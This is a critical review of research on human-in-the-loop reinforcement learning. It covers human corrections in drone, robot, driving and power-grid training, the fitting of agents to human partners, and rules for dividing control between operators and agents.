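In the simple scenario, the intruder starts about a kilometre from the zone and passes through three fixed points. In the complex one, it passes through a single point that changes at random each time. A person directs the defending drones by clicking waypoints on a map. When a drone has no waypoints left, its own policy takes over again.

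| Who controlled the defenders | Wins, simple scenario | Wins, complex scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 60% | 53% |
| People | 62% | 64% |
| Agent trained without human help | About 90% | About 80% |

Islam and colleagues next tested whether human input could speed up the training. Eleven volunteers, most with no experience of drones or defence, first controlled all the defenders themselves. Later, they watched a trained agent and redirected its drones when they thought it was making a mistake. The team kept 500 winning episodes of each kind and used each set to help train a new agent from scratch. Human data made up 30 per cent of every batch, and the margin was again 0.8.

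In the complex scenario, the agent that learned from corrected episodes passed an 80 per cent win rate within 1,000 training episodes. The unaided agent needed 3,500 episodes according to one part of the study and at least 5,000 according to another. The corrected episodes also raised the final win rate by about 10 per cent.

Full human demonstrations sped up learning compared with no demonstrations, but their effect did not differ detectably from that of 500 episodes recorded by a trained agent acting alone. The corrected episodes helped more than either, which suggests that the volunteers' corrections contributed something beyond the skill of the agent they were correcting.

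Islam and colleagues think the corrected episodes helped by adding variety. These episodes covered 2,761 more distinct positions than the human demonstrations and 4,116 more than the agent's recordings. The explanation is reasonable, but three datasets cannot establish it. A proper test would vary the range of positions while holding the source of the data constant.

There are two other reasons for caution. The method needs a good agent for people to correct, and the 1,000 episodes do not include that agent's training. The same volunteers also gave demonstrations first, so their corrections may have been better partly because they had practised.

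### Whether the team beat both partners

Islam and colleagues conclude that human-AI collaboration outperforms both people and autonomous agents. But they don't report a win rate for a person and an agent defending the airport together, which they would need to support this conclusion. The agent that beat the unaided agent played alone, and people had contributed only to its training data.

The study therefore supports using people as teachers, but it provides little evidence about whether a person should supervise the drones during an attack. The agent also outperformed people, 80 per cent to 64. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, human-AI teams usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the people.

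The claim also concerns the volunteers' workload, which they rated after each round using the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire with six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. They rated correcting the agent as less mentally demanding, less effortful and less frustrating than controlling all five drones. Physical demand did not differ detectably, and the difference in time pressure was no longer statistically significant after correcting for six comparisons.

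One would expect a lower workload when an agent does most of the flying, but familiarity with the task and the map could explain some of the difference, because everybody controlled the drones first and made corrections second. Half the volunteers should have started with corrections. The questionnaire also asked people to compare each scale with "the previous round", which makes the answers from the first round hard to interpret.

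The performance score measures how successful people felt, so it adds no evidence that the team played better. People correcting an agent that usually wins will tend to feel successful whether or not their corrections help. Only 11 of the 30 people who agreed to take part finished the study, and those who found it tiresome may have been the most likely to drop out.

The scenario may also have understated what people can do, because it had only one intruder. Nobody had to decide which threat mattered most, a judgement that a designer might want a person to make.

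### How much advice, and from whom

Arabneydi and colleagues, whose team overlaps with the first, built a similar simulator with several intruders and varied how often an adviser chose the agent's action. With advice 10 per cent of the time, the agent learned faster and won more often than without advice. At 20 per cent it did better still, and its results varied less across ten training runs. At 100 per cent, which is pure imitation, it performed poorly from starting positions it had not met in training.

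The last result fits with a check in the airport study, where Islam and colleagues filled 30, 50 or 70 per cent of each batch with demonstrations recorded from a trained agent and found no significant difference. Recording more demonstrations did help, with 5,000 better than 2,500 and 10,000 better still. The exact mix seems to matter little as long as the agent still learns from a fair amount of its own experience.

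The 10 and 20 per cent figures may not apply to people, because the advisers in training were both programs, one a hand-written rule and the other a previously trained agent. They gave advice at random moments and always followed the same logic. A person is more likely to step in when something looks wrong, and will sometimes be mistaken, tired or inconsistent. Each piece of advice from a person might therefore teach the agent either more or less than advice from a program.

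Only a later demonstration involved a real person. Three intruders attacked five defenders, and the two intruders nearest the zone were decoys for the third. The trained agents chased the decoys and lost. In a second run, a human operator recognised the trick and redirected the drones in time.

This is a good example of a person coping with something that nobody had prepared the system for, but it involved only one attack and one operator, so we can't tell from it how often people would succeed. The weakness was in a fixed rule that sent each defender after the closest enemy, not in the learned policy, which only steered the defender there. With more defenders than intruders, a rule that kept at least one defender on every intruder might have been enough, but the operator had the advantage of being able to respond before anyone had written one.

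### Robots and cars with people at the controls

The robot experiments of Luo and colleagues provide stronger evidence about corrections, because real people corrected real machines and the final tests had no person involved. Training has four steps:

1. An operator moves the robot by hand control to collect about 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure. A network learns to tell them apart and then supplies the reward. This takes about five minutes.
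2. The operator records 20 to 30 demonstrations of the task.
3. The robot practises, and the operator takes over with a hand-held 3D controller when it gets stuck or heads for trouble.
4. The operator steps in less as the robot improves, until it works unaided.

The tasks included fitting a car dashboard, assembling furniture and threading a timing belt over pulleys. Most took 1 to 2.5 hours to learn, and the timing belt took 6. Every finished policy succeeded in all of its test trials. On most tasks, Luo and colleagues also trained a policy by imitation alone, with a similar number of corrections. Across all tasks, the imitation-based policies succeeded about half the time and took 9.6 seconds on average, compared with 5.4 seconds for the policies that also learned from rewards. Learning from rewards encourages speed because discounting makes an early success worth more than a late one,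 while imitation gives a policy no incentive to become faster than its teacher.

Corrections worked best when they were short and specific, and the operator let the robot explore freely in between. Long takeovers that finished the task for the robot distorted its learning by making its value estimates too optimistic, especially early in training.

Some movements are too fast for a person to correct. A robot that used a whip to knock a single block out of a wooden tower learned instead from 30 demonstrations and its own practice. Demonstrations without corrections were also enough for a perfect score at flipping an object in a pan. But on the dashboard task, even 200 demonstrations without corrections produced no successes.

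Driving research shows that corrections can make training less dangerous. In *Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), people supervised a simulated car and took over with a steering wheel. Whenever somebody did, the human's action received a value of +1 and the action it replaced received −1. Training then spread these values to nearby situations, without using any reward for good driving. After 50,000 steps, 15,000 of them under human control, the car practised alone for another 950,000. It followed a policy trained to maximise reward when it could predict with confidence that this would do better, and otherwise followed the policy it had learned from people.

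| Training method | Steps under human control | Total steps | Collisions in training | Test journeys completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial and error only (best of five methods) | None | 1,000,000 | About 7,440 | 77% |
| Imitation of recorded driving | 50,000 | 50,000 | 23, by the human drivers | 0% |
| Imitation with takeovers | 34,900 | 50,000 | 56 | 30% |
| Takeovers scored +1 and −1 | 15,000 | 50,000 | 32 | 83% |
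| The same, then practice alone | 15,000 | 1,000,000 | 176 | 91% |

The human drivers completed 97 per cent of journeys but had more collisions per journey than the final agent (0.39 against 0.16), so it is not obvious which drove better. The large reduction in training collisions matters more to anybody who plans to train on a real system, although even 32 collisions would be far too many on a public road.

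An agent may also pick up its teachers' habits. In *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (2022), Li, Peng and Zhou trained a car from human takeovers and limited how much it could rely on them. It learned quickly and safely, but drove slowly and yielded too often at junctions. People usually rescue a car by slowing it down, so the corrections contained many examples of braking and few of confident driving. The second stage that Li and colleagues added, in which the car practises alone, is one way to reduce this bias.

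The teachers do not always need special skill. In *Toward Human-in-the-Loop AI* (2022), Wu and colleagues asked 40 people to guide a simulated car as it learned. Their guidance sped up training and improved the result, and they did not need any particular driving expertise. But it is easy to recognise when a car is leaving its lane, so the finding may not extend to faults on a power grid.

Research in 2026 has mostly extended these methods rather than replaced them. *ReF-HIL* (2026) shapes a robot's value estimates around actions close to those its human teacher chose. It still starts with 20 demonstrations per task and continues with corrections. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) describes a growing use of corrections to fine-tune vision-language-action models, large pretrained networks that turn camera images and written instructions into movement. It criticises existing methods for making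 the robot learn a whole task through reinforcement learning when only some stages need it, and for doing too little to handle changes in what the camera sees.

All these tasks suit human teachers unusually well. An attempt lasts seconds or minutes, anybody can see whether it worked, and the operator can reset the scene and try again. By contrast, a grid dispatcher may wait weeks for a serious fault, and might not know for hours whether a remedy was good.

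### When the human is a program

Studies of power grids often use a program in place of the person, because researchers avoid training agents on live networks. *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation* (Akter and Nazaripouya, 2026) simulates a small local network with solar panels, batteries and capacitor banks (devices that support the voltage). The agent must keep the voltage within 5 per cent of its normal level while wasting little power.

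Before the agent's action takes effect, a simulator predicts the resulting voltages. If any would fall outside the limits, the "human guidance" module looks for a correction. It first tries switching a capacitor, then adjusts the batteries, and if necessary searches across the whole network. The agent learns from both the rejected and the corrected action. It stores the rejected action in memory with a reward at least a fixed amount lower than the corrected action's, and a separate loss trains the policy to choose actions closer to the correction.

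Akter and Nazaripouya then switched the corrections off and tested each policy alone for 50 simulated days, with one decision an hour. Their policy produced no voltage violations. The four alternatives broke the voltage limits in 0.36 to 2.8 per cent of readings and wasted more power. This was the right way to test the policies, since an agent can look safe during training only because something keeps correcting its mistakes.

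The result is strong evidence about learning from corrections but weak evidence about human operators. The module checks every action and can test a correction before applying it. A real operator would get tired, miss some violations, and might correct the same situation differently on different days. If a program can find a safe correction for most violations, a designer could leave it running after training as a safety guard, and it is then unclear what a human teacher would add.

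It makes sense to develop a method using advice from a program before asking people for their time. Readers should check who or what gave the advice in a study, because "human-in-the-loop" in a title can refer to a person, a hand-written rule or another trained agent.

### What the human hours cost

Researchers have worried about how much human time these methods require for almost as long as the methods have existed. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes an attempt to train Atari-playing agents without a single catastrophe, meaning an outcome the researchers had declared unacceptable. A person watched for about four hours and blocked dangerous actions. A second network learned to imitate the blocking and then took over. This prevented every catastrophe when the danger was simple to recognise, but only reduced the number when the danger was more complex.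 The researchers concluded that the method would need an infeasible amount of human labour in harder environments.

The reason is that people have to watch many safe actions to find a few dangerous ones:

human time = seconds per action × dangerous examples needed ÷ share of actions that are dangerous

Suppose a person takes one second to judge an action, and the network needs 1,000 examples of dangerous actions. The work takes about 28 hours if one action in 100 is dangerous, but about 2,800 hours, well over a year of full-time work, if one in 10,000 is. The agent also takes longer to teach as it improves, because its mistakes become rarer.

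Later methods require much less human effort. In Luo and colleagues' work, a carefully designed low-level controller limited the robot's movements and made random exploration safe, so the operator did not have to prevent every error and could concentrate on helping the robot learn.

Whether corrections are worth a person's time depends on the training they replace. In the airport study, an episode took a volunteer about a minute, so 500 corrected wins required more than eight hours of human attention. They saved the new agent a few thousand simulated episodes, which a computer could have run unattended. For an agent that trains entirely in a simulator, that saving doesn't justify the hours unless the final policy is also better, as it was here. On a physical robot, where each attempt takes real time and can break something, a few hours of corrections are easy to justify.

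### Choosing the kind and amount of input

A designer should first train an agent without human help, if a simulator makes that safe. The designer can then see whether the agent needs human help, and has a baseline for measuring how much that help adds. The choice of what kind of help to use depends mainly on what data already exist and whether a person can act fast enough.

| Situation | Suitable input | Evidence |
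|---|---|---|
| The agent reaches the required standard in a good simulator | None, or recordings from an earlier agent to save time | In the simple airport scenario, 2,500 such recordings more than halved the training needed to reach 90%, with no gain in the final result (Islam and colleagues) |
| Records of competent operation exist, and mistakes on the real system are costly | Demonstrations from the records, followed by learning from rewards | Much better early performance in 41 of 42 games (Hester and colleagues) |
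| People can recognise the agent's mistakes and step in before they do harm | A few demonstrations, then short corrections | Robot assembly and simulated driving (Luo and colleagues; Li and colleagues) |
| The action is too fast for anybody to correct | Demonstrations only | The robot with the whip (Luo and colleagues) |
| People know success when they see it but cannot write a formula for it | Labelled examples of success and failure | The image-based reward for robots (Luo and colleagues) |
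| A simulator can predict the harm and find a remedy | Corrections from a program | Voltage control (Akter and Nazaripouya) |

Existing records take no extra human time to collect, and control rooms produce a lot of them. But as Hester and colleagues point out, a demonstrator may rely on information that the agent's state does not include. If a dispatcher shut down a line because of a phone call, the agent will see only a healthy line and a shutdown, and may learn to shut down healthy lines. Somebody who knows the work should remove such cases or add the missing information to the state.

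Islam and colleagues selected only successful episodes. This removes the worst examples but not all the bad decisions, since a team can win despite a mistake. It also discards failed attempts in difficult situations, where the agent may most need examples. A better selection would include difficult cases that an experienced operator handled well, even if the outcome was poor.

No study here establishes how much input real operators should give. For short robot tasks, 20 to 30 demonstrations followed by an hour or two of corrections is a reasonable first attempt. A reasonable starting point for each training batch is 30 to 50 per cent human data, and the batch should always include some of the agent's own experience. Beyond that, examples of new situations will probably help more than further examples of familiar ones.

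Designers should decide when to stop collecting corrections by testing the agent without human help. A teacher may take over less often because the agent has improved, but also because the teacher is bored or trusts the agent too much. After every hour or so of corrections, the designer can run the agent alone on a fixed set of cases, including rare and dangerous ones, and compare the improvement with the hours people spent. If the score has stopped rising but people still take over often, the agent may lack information that its teachers have and that more corrections will not supply.

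## Making the agent's behaviour fit the people who work with it

An agent that does well when tested alone can still be a poor partner. Its training may not have included drivers who react four seconds late, follow half of the advice, or expect other road users to behave in familiar ways. In the previous section, people taught agents how to do a task. To make an agent a good partner, a designer also needs information about the people it will work with.

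### Why cooperation is different from competition

Many well-known game-playing agents learned by self-play, practising against copies of themselves. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) explains why this works less well when the players share a score. In a game like Go, the agent plans for the strongest reply, so a human mistake only helps it. In a cooperative task, a plan that relies on the partner making the best move fails if they make a different one. In the paper's example, the agent chooses a path worth 8 points if the partner makes the best next move, but the partner makes a different move and both get 1.

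Suppose the agent also had a safe option worth 5 points whatever the partner did. If the partner plays their part with probability *p*, the ambitious option is worth on average

8p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 7p

The ambitious option averages more than the safe option's 5 points only if the partner plays their part more than about 57 per cent of the time. An agent that practises with copies of itself will learn the ambitious option, because its partner nearly always plays its part. With a person who does so half the time, the ambitious option averages 4.5 points, so the safe one is better. The agent can learn to choose the safe option with such a person only if its training includes partners who sometimes do something else.

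### Speed advice that a driver can follow

On a crowded road, small changes in speed can grow into waves of stopping and starting, and a single well-driven car can dampen them. A computer-driven car can adjust its speed several times a second. People need two or three seconds to notice an instruction and act on it, according to *PeRP*, an early simulation study of personalised advice by Hasan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023).

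Sridhar and Wu proposed in 2021 that an advisory system hold each recommendation for a fixed time. Their system recommended an acceleration. Hasan and colleagues' version recommends a speed instead, because people find that easier to follow. Its policy takes the car's speed, the speed of the car in front and the gap between them as inputs, then recommends one speed for the whole hold. A driver who takes four seconds to respond follows the current advice for only one second of a five-second hold, but for six seconds of a ten-second hold.

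Hasan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) found in *Cooperative Advisory Residual Policies for Congestion Mitigation* that even when each recommended speed was held for a period, it could jump by more than 20 metres a second (about 45 mph) from one period to the next. The reward was just the advised car's own speed, which encouraged tailgating and did nothing to discourage these jumps. The agent was also trained as if the driver would match any speed exactly.

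Hasan and colleagues began by adding a model of the driver to the simulator:

driver's speed now = advice σ seconds ago + m + k

The delay σ is between 2 and 6 seconds. The offset *m* is a habit of driving up to 7.5 metres a second above or below the advice, and *k* is a small random error. A second policy then learned to add a correction to the speed that the original policy recommended. If the original policy recommends 8 metres a second to somebody who always drives 2.5 below the advice, the car travels at 5.5. A correction of +2.5 raises the advice to 10.5, so the car travels at 8. Training a correction took about half as long as training a new policy from scratch.

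They also changed the reward, which became

average over all cars of (speed − gap to the car in front) − 0.5 × change in advice

The published formula has a plus sign before the last term, which would reward jumps, but the text describes this term as a way to keep changes small. The gap term was meant to prevent tailgating, but it could not have affected which policy scored best, because the test track was a single-lane ring, where the gaps between cars always add up to the same total.

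The last addition was an estimate of each driver's habits. One neural network compresses a recent stretch of driving into two numbers, and another is trained to reconstruct the driving from them. Two numbers cannot hold every detail, so training favours the details that best distinguish one stretch of driving from another. The advice policy receives these numbers as extra inputs. Hasan and colleagues trained one pair of networks for delay and another for offset.

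### Sixteen drivers in a simulator

Sixteen people, with an average age of 23, drove on the simulated ring among 39 computer-driven cars. Each completed nine trials of up to five minutes, covering three policies and three hold times. A green band on the speedometer showed the recommended speed. Hasan and colleagues scored each trial as the car's average speed in metres a second minus the base-10 logarithm of the speed's standard deviation, so fast and steady driving scored highest.

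| Hold time | Original held-speed policy | With driver model and new reward | With inferred habits as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 5.99 | 7.03 (+17%) | 6.23 (+4%) |
| 7 seconds | 5.34 | 6.56 (+23%) | 6.46 (+21%) |
| 10 seconds | 4.82 | 6.62 (+37%) | 6.79 (+41%) |

These are large gains, but the score mostly measures speed. Halving the variation in speed adds only 0.3 points, the same as driving 0.3 metres a second faster. With ten-second holds, the drivers' average speed rose from about 11 mph to 15 or 16 mph, but the variation in speed hardly changed, so there is little evidence that they drove more smoothly.

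Inferring drivers' habits did not consistently help. Even in simulation, a policy that received each driver's true delay and offset did no better overall than one that received neither. Hasan and colleagues point out that habits often can't be observed; a slow reaction, for example, doesn't show if the advice stays the same. The policy can also detect that a car is going too slowly and recommend a higher speed without identifying the cause.

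Drivers' comfort depended more on the hold time than on the policy. With the driver model and new reward, lengthening the hold from five to ten seconds cut the average workload rating from 10.7 to 6.4 and raised usability from 48 to 72.5 out of 100. Drivers reported the lowest workload with the original policy at every hold time, perhaps because it sometimes recommended the same slow speed for a whole trial. That was easy to follow, but one participant felt responsible for the traffic jam. In interviews, drivers disliked jumps of more than about 10 mph and said they would rather hear "speed up" or "slow down" than an exact speed.

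Drivers received advice in every trial, so the study shows that the new advice worked better than the old, but not that either was better than leaving drivers alone. In simulation, recommending a constant 8.65 metres a second scored 6.50, about as well as the original policy, but nobody tested this with people. The researchers also asked participants to do their best to follow the advice, so the results give little indication of whether ordinary motorists would.

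### When some drivers ignore the advice

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning to Maximize Arterial Usage during Extreme Congestion*, Dutta, Jain and colleagues (2023) simulated a crash on 2.6 miles of Interstate 5 near Seattle. Every ten minutes, an agent chose how long signs should direct the right-hand lane off the freeway at each of two exits, up to 30 per cent of the time. The diverted cars used local roads and rejoined the freeway further on. When every driver complied, the best agent raised average speed by up to 21 per cent compared with no detours.

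Dutta and colleagues then kept some of the cars meant to detour on the freeway. Average speed dropped sharply when compliance fell from 100 to 80 per cent, and only a little more at 60 per cent. They conclude that the damage levels off, but it cannot do so completely, because with no compliance there are no detours and no benefit. Three compliance levels are too few to show where the rest of the benefit disappears.

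The agent also had little room to compensate. After the crash, it was already using the first exit about 27 per cent of the time. If 80 per cent of drivers complied, the signs would have to be on 34 per cent of the time to divert as many cars, which is over the limit. The limit exists to keep local roads from filling up, so it would make more sense to apply it to the number of cars that leave than to the number advised to leave.

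In *Route Recommendations for Traffic Management Under Learned Partial Driver Compliance*, Bang, Cho and colleagues (2025) plan for some drivers ignoring the recommendations. Their system calculates the best traffic flow for the whole network, learns from past decisions how drivers respond to recommendations, and chooses recommendations that should bring the actual flow close to the best one. For example, if 300 cars ought to take a side road and 60 per cent of drivers comply, the system should recommend it to 500. This method reduced travel times on a simulated grid of streets.

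*AI Recommendation Systems for Lane-Changing Using Adherence-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies an agent that advises the driver of a single car, who follows its lane advice half of the time. The agent recommended moving right, away from a congested lane, so that the driver would be less likely to end up in the queue after ignoring a later recommendation. Travel improved in simulation.

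A fixed compliance rate, such as the 5 per cent used to train the Nashville agents, doesn't account for how the advice itself affects compliance. Hasan and colleagues' participants said that large jumps made them want to ignore the system altogether. Poor advice can therefore reduce compliance with the good advice that follows.

### Experiments with partners in a game

Carroll and colleagues tested agents as partners in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, then plate and serve it, and both receive the same reward. Some agents learned by self-play. Others practised with a network that had learned to imitate people from about 16 recorded games for each of five kitchens.

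Sixty people then each played with one type of agent. The agent trained with the imitated person scored higher than the best self-play agent in three kitchens and about the same in the other two. The overall difference was statistically significant. In a ring-shaped kitchen, self-play agents usually moved in only one direction for a given part of the task, and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. The agent trained with the imitated person usually adapted to the player's route when the agent was carrying onions.

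The advantage was smaller with real people than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suspect this is because people learned to work around the self-play agents' habits, which the simulated person could not do. They also found that a bad model of a person can be worse than none. A program that planned precisely around one simulated partner got stuck in loops when it played with a slightly different one.

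The training partner may have helped because it was varied, whether or not it resembled a person. *Controllable Complementarity* (McDonald and Gonzalez, 2025) provides some support for this, using an agent trained without human recordings. In each practice game, the agent randomly received extra rewards or penalties for jobs such as adding onions or delivering soup, so it experienced many styles of play. Fifty-nine people scored higher with this agent than with a self-play agent in four of the five kitchens.

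*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) also reports success with varied training. In tests with 25 people on one kitchen layout, its agent was the only one of four to beat the average score of an expert human partner, though the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045). So a designer without recordings of people may still get much of the benefit.

However, the range of practice partners has to cover what people actually want. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an agent that had practised with a range of partners who all made onion soup. When it worked with a person who collected only tomatoes, it added onions to them and produced soups worth nothing.

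### What people prefer in a partner

In McDonald and Gonzalez's second experiment, 116 people played with three versions of the agent. They could adjust the first version by encouraging or discouraging two of its jobs. They could see the second version's settings but not change them, and the third version's settings were hidden. When offered a choice for the last round, most people chose the adjustable version.

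When scores were equal, people rated the adjustable partner as more effective and more enjoyable than the one with visible but fixed settings. The difference in perceived effectiveness was about as large as if the team had delivered one and a half more dishes. People did not find the adjustable partner more predictable, so seeing the settings seems to have been enough to make a partner predictable. They also lowered their ratings more when a partner departed from settings they had chosen themselves.

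In three of the five kitchens, people tended to encourage one job and discourage the other, even though other settings scored as well or better. McDonald and Gonzalez interpret this as a preference for predictability over points. This is reasonable, but people had only three practice rounds with the adjustable partner in each kitchen and may not have known which settings scored best.

Preference also did not match performance in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everybody's cards except their own and give each other hints. *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) found that people clearly preferred a partner with hand-written rules to one trained by reinforcement learning, although their scores with the two did not differ detectably. Agents that learn Hanabi together can develop obscure conventions. Carroll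 and colleagues mention agents that used the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable, which no person would guess.

### Advice in an air traffic controller's own style

When two aircraft are on course to pass too close together, controllers differ in which one they turn, in which direction, and how much space they leave. Westin argues in *Strategic Conformance* (2017) that controllers sometimes reject automated advice because its approach differs from their own.

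The MUFASA project tested personalised advice by showing 16 controllers disguised replays of their own earlier solutions. They accepted these more often than other solutions, and responded faster, but still rejected 61 of the 256 replays (24 per cent), according to TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*. In *Automation Transparency and Personalized Decision Support*, nine trainees also accepted advice more often when it matched their own solutions, but the difference was not statistically significant.

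The controllers may have been inconsistent, or reluctant to take advice from anyone. In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn examined both explanations and the effect of the display in a study of 14 controllers.

A later project, MAHALO, replaced the replays with computer models. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues describe a study of 32 controllers in Italy and Sweden. Each first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Weeks later, they received recommendations based on their own solutions or the group's, or generated by a reinforcement-learning agent that aimed for safe separation and short detours without using any controller's data. They could accept a recommendation, adjust the heading slightly, or make a larger change. The Swedish controllers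 could also reject it.

Westin and colleagues report these responses as ranked categories, not acceptance rates, so the results cannot be compared directly with the 76 per cent.

| Simulation | Generally accepted as given | Often changed |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, conflict A | Optimised advice | Personal and group advice |
| Italy, conflict B | No significant difference | No significant difference |
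| Sweden, conflict A | Personal advice | Optimised and group advice |
| Sweden, conflict B | Personal and group advice | Optimised advice |

Personal advice did well in Sweden but not in Italy. One reason may be that it was not closely tailored to each controller, since each recommendation was based on only six examples and most controllers did not solve the same conflict the same way every time. The optimised advice also differed between the countries, with a target separation between aircraft of about 7 nautical miles in Italy and more than 10 in Sweden.

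This distance seems to have mattered a good deal, as controllers who normally left a similar amount of space generally responded better to the optimised advice. In one Italian condition, the median controller in this group kept the planned distance, while the median controller in the other group changed it by 2.6 nautical miles. Westin and colleagues suggest studying a system that optimises its advice but lets controllers adjust settings such as the separation distance. Such a system would need far less data than a complete model of each controller, and it would give them the kind of control that people liked in the cooking game.

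### What fitting the agent to people costs

An agent designed around people can predict their mistakes without copying them, and it need not perform worse. Carroll and colleagues' agent learned to work with an imperfect cook while still trying to earn the highest score, and in some kitchens a person paired with it outscored two people working together. Similarly, a driver model includes late reactions so that the advice can allow for them.

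Advice based on a controller's own past decisions can reinforce that person's bad habits. It is also less useful as a second opinion, because a machine that imitates its user tends to make the same errors. It is therefore safer to match a controller's style only when choosing among solutions that have already passed the same safety checks.

The loss of performance can be small. For the policy with the driver model and new reward, lengthening holds from five seconds to ten lowered the simulator score by 2 per cent with simulated drivers and 6 per cent with real ones. The real drivers were about 0.6 metres a second slower on average, and their workload rating fell by 40 per cent. That makes the longer holds worthwhile for a system that depends on drivers continuing to use it.

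Following a person's preference can improve the result. Tomato soup may be worth less than onion soup, but it is worth more than the useless mixture the agent made by ignoring its partner. It makes sense to accommodate people when the plan needs their cooperation and their preference is safe, but less so when the agent can act without them. Westin and colleagues also see little point in personalising advice when the best answer is clear or operators already agree on it.

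People also adapt, which can undo the fit. If a system recommends 10.5 metres a second to get a driver to travel at 8, the driver may eventually notice that the advice is always too fast and start driving further below it. The driver models here don't include this change because they treat drivers' habits as fixed, so a designer should check them against what drivers do after weeks of use.

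## Dividing control while the system runs

Even when an agent suits its human partner well, the two will sometimes choose different actions at the same moment. A designer can combine the two actions or let one party control the system at a time.

### Blending and switching

Blending takes a weighted average of the two actions:

a = w × agent's action + (1 − w) × person's action

The weight *w* runs from 0, where the person has full control, to 1, where the agent does. *Shared Autonomy for Proximal Teaching* (Srivastava, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2025) used this formula in a racing simulator to find out which skills a novice was ready to learn. In one mode, the agent had a weight of 0.8 on the steering and brakes, and the novice kept control of the accelerator. The agent was a path planner with a conventional controller, but the formula works the same way for an agent trained by reinforcement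 learning.

Averaging the agent's and the person's steering commands works when they differ only in degree. If the agent steers 4 degrees left and the person 6, equal weights give 5, which is close to both. But suppose there is an obstacle ahead, and the car must turn at least 8 degrees in either direction to miss it. The agent turns 10 degrees left and the person turns 10 degrees right. Either choice would be safe alone, but with equal weights the car drives straight into the obstacle. A weight of 0.8 on the agent turns the car only 6 degrees left, which is still too little, and any weight between 0.1 and 0.9 causes a collision.

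One remedy is for the operator and the robot to share control of the planned path rather than the steering. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *A Shared Control Framework for Mobile Robots with Planning-Level Intention Prediction*, used reinforcement learning to train a robot to predict where its operator wants to go and redraw its path to match. When the path suits the operator, the robot drives itself. In a trial with ten people and a real robot, operators spent 60.4 per cent less time giving commands than when driving it directly. A simpler, hand-written form of shared control achieved most of that saving, and the learned version improved on it by 10.1 per cent.

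Another remedy is to let the person and the robot act at once but have the robot predict what the person will do. In Ascencio Trejo, Pieters and Alcan's *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (2026), the robot holds several models of how a person might behave. It compares the person's actual movement with each model's prediction, updates the models' probabilities, and picks the action with the lowest expected cost. If it expected the person to go right, for example, it could go right too. The method was tested in simulation and can only recognise behaviour that resembles one of its stored models.

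Switching avoids the problem of averages because only one party has control at a time. It also frees the person from giving commands at every step. However, it requires a handover, in which control may pass to somebody who is not ready for it.

### Who may start a switch

The person, the agent or a separate rule can start a change of control. The person can override the agent, but must first notice a problem. The agent can signal that it needs help, which works only if it can detect its own limits. A separate rule transfers control when a measurement, such as the distance from the centre of the lane, passes a limit. This rule covers only the conditions its designers thought of.

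The person and the agent need not have equal rights to take control. Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, propose a model called Flip-Team. In this model, the agent can take over from the person only if both agree, but the person can take over from the agent without its agreement.

This fits how most operators would expect to work with a machine. However, the agent is not allowed to take over even if the person falls asleep at the controls, so a real system would need an exception.

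### When a takeover is worth its cost

Somebody who takes over has to stop what they were doing and work out what is happening. Flip-Team weighs this cost against the benefit of human control. Suppose the agent is in control, and let Δ be the extra future cost of leaving it there rather than having the person in control. Taking over costs the person *h*, and asking for a handover costs the agent *a*. The last quantity, *p*, is the person's tendency to override, meaning the probability that they take control when the agent hasn't asked them to. The team has three choices:

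| Choice | Expected cost, compared with having the person in control already |
|---|---|
| Leave the agent in control | Δ |
| The person overrides | (1 − p)Δ + h |
| Both agree to a handover | h + a |

Overriding beats leaving the agent in control if Δ is greater than h/p, and it beats an agreed handover if Δ is less than a/(1 − p). Both can hold only if

p ≥ h / (h + a)

In their main test, Banik and Hovakimyan set *h* to 0.3 and *a* to 0.2, which puts the threshold for worthwhile intervention at *p* = 0.6. For a person with a *p* of 0.7, overriding is the best choice when Δ is between about 0.43 and 0.67. Below that range the agent should stay in control, and above it the person and the agent should agree to a handover. If *p* falls below 0.6, overriding is never the best choice, and the designer should alert the person, make takeovers easier, or have the agent ask.

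One weakness of the model is that it counts the full takeover cost *h* even when the person does nothing. If it counted *h* only for actual takeovers, overriding would beat inaction whenever Δ was greater than *h*, regardless of *p*. The formula makes more sense in the companion paper, Banik and Hovakimyan's *Flip-Team* (2026), where *p* is the chance that an attempted override succeeds.

The derivation also omits the comparison between an agreed handover and leaving the agent in control. By the costs in the table, the handover is the better choice when Δ is greater than h + a, which is 0.5 here. For people with a low *p*, the published rule switches at a different point, so it isn't optimal.

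The test was a simulated control task with no human participant. A small drone had to descend to a target height in 30 steps of a tenth of a second. The "person" was a second controller, which corrected errors faster at a higher cost, and *p* followed a fixed schedule of 0.3, then 0.7, then 0.4. Banik and Hovakimyan averaged the results over 1,000 runs:

| Strategy | Total cost | Average number of switches | Time under "human" control |
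|---|---|---|---|
| Agent always in control | 45.6 | 0 | 0% |
| "Person" always in control | 43.2 | 0 | 100% |
| "Person" takes over when the error is large | 55.3 | 0.92 | 41% |
| Flip-Team | 40.5 | 1.8 | 56% |

The cost under Flip-Team was 6 per cent lower than under constant human control and 11 per cent lower than under constant agent control. The paper's conclusion gives reductions of 35 and 47 per cent, which do not match its results. The simple error rule, the kind an engineer might try first, did worse than never switching. In the companion paper's simulated lane-keeping task, Flip-Team reduced the worst-case cost by about 19 per cent compared with the agent alone, but by only about 1 per cent compared with the "person" alone.

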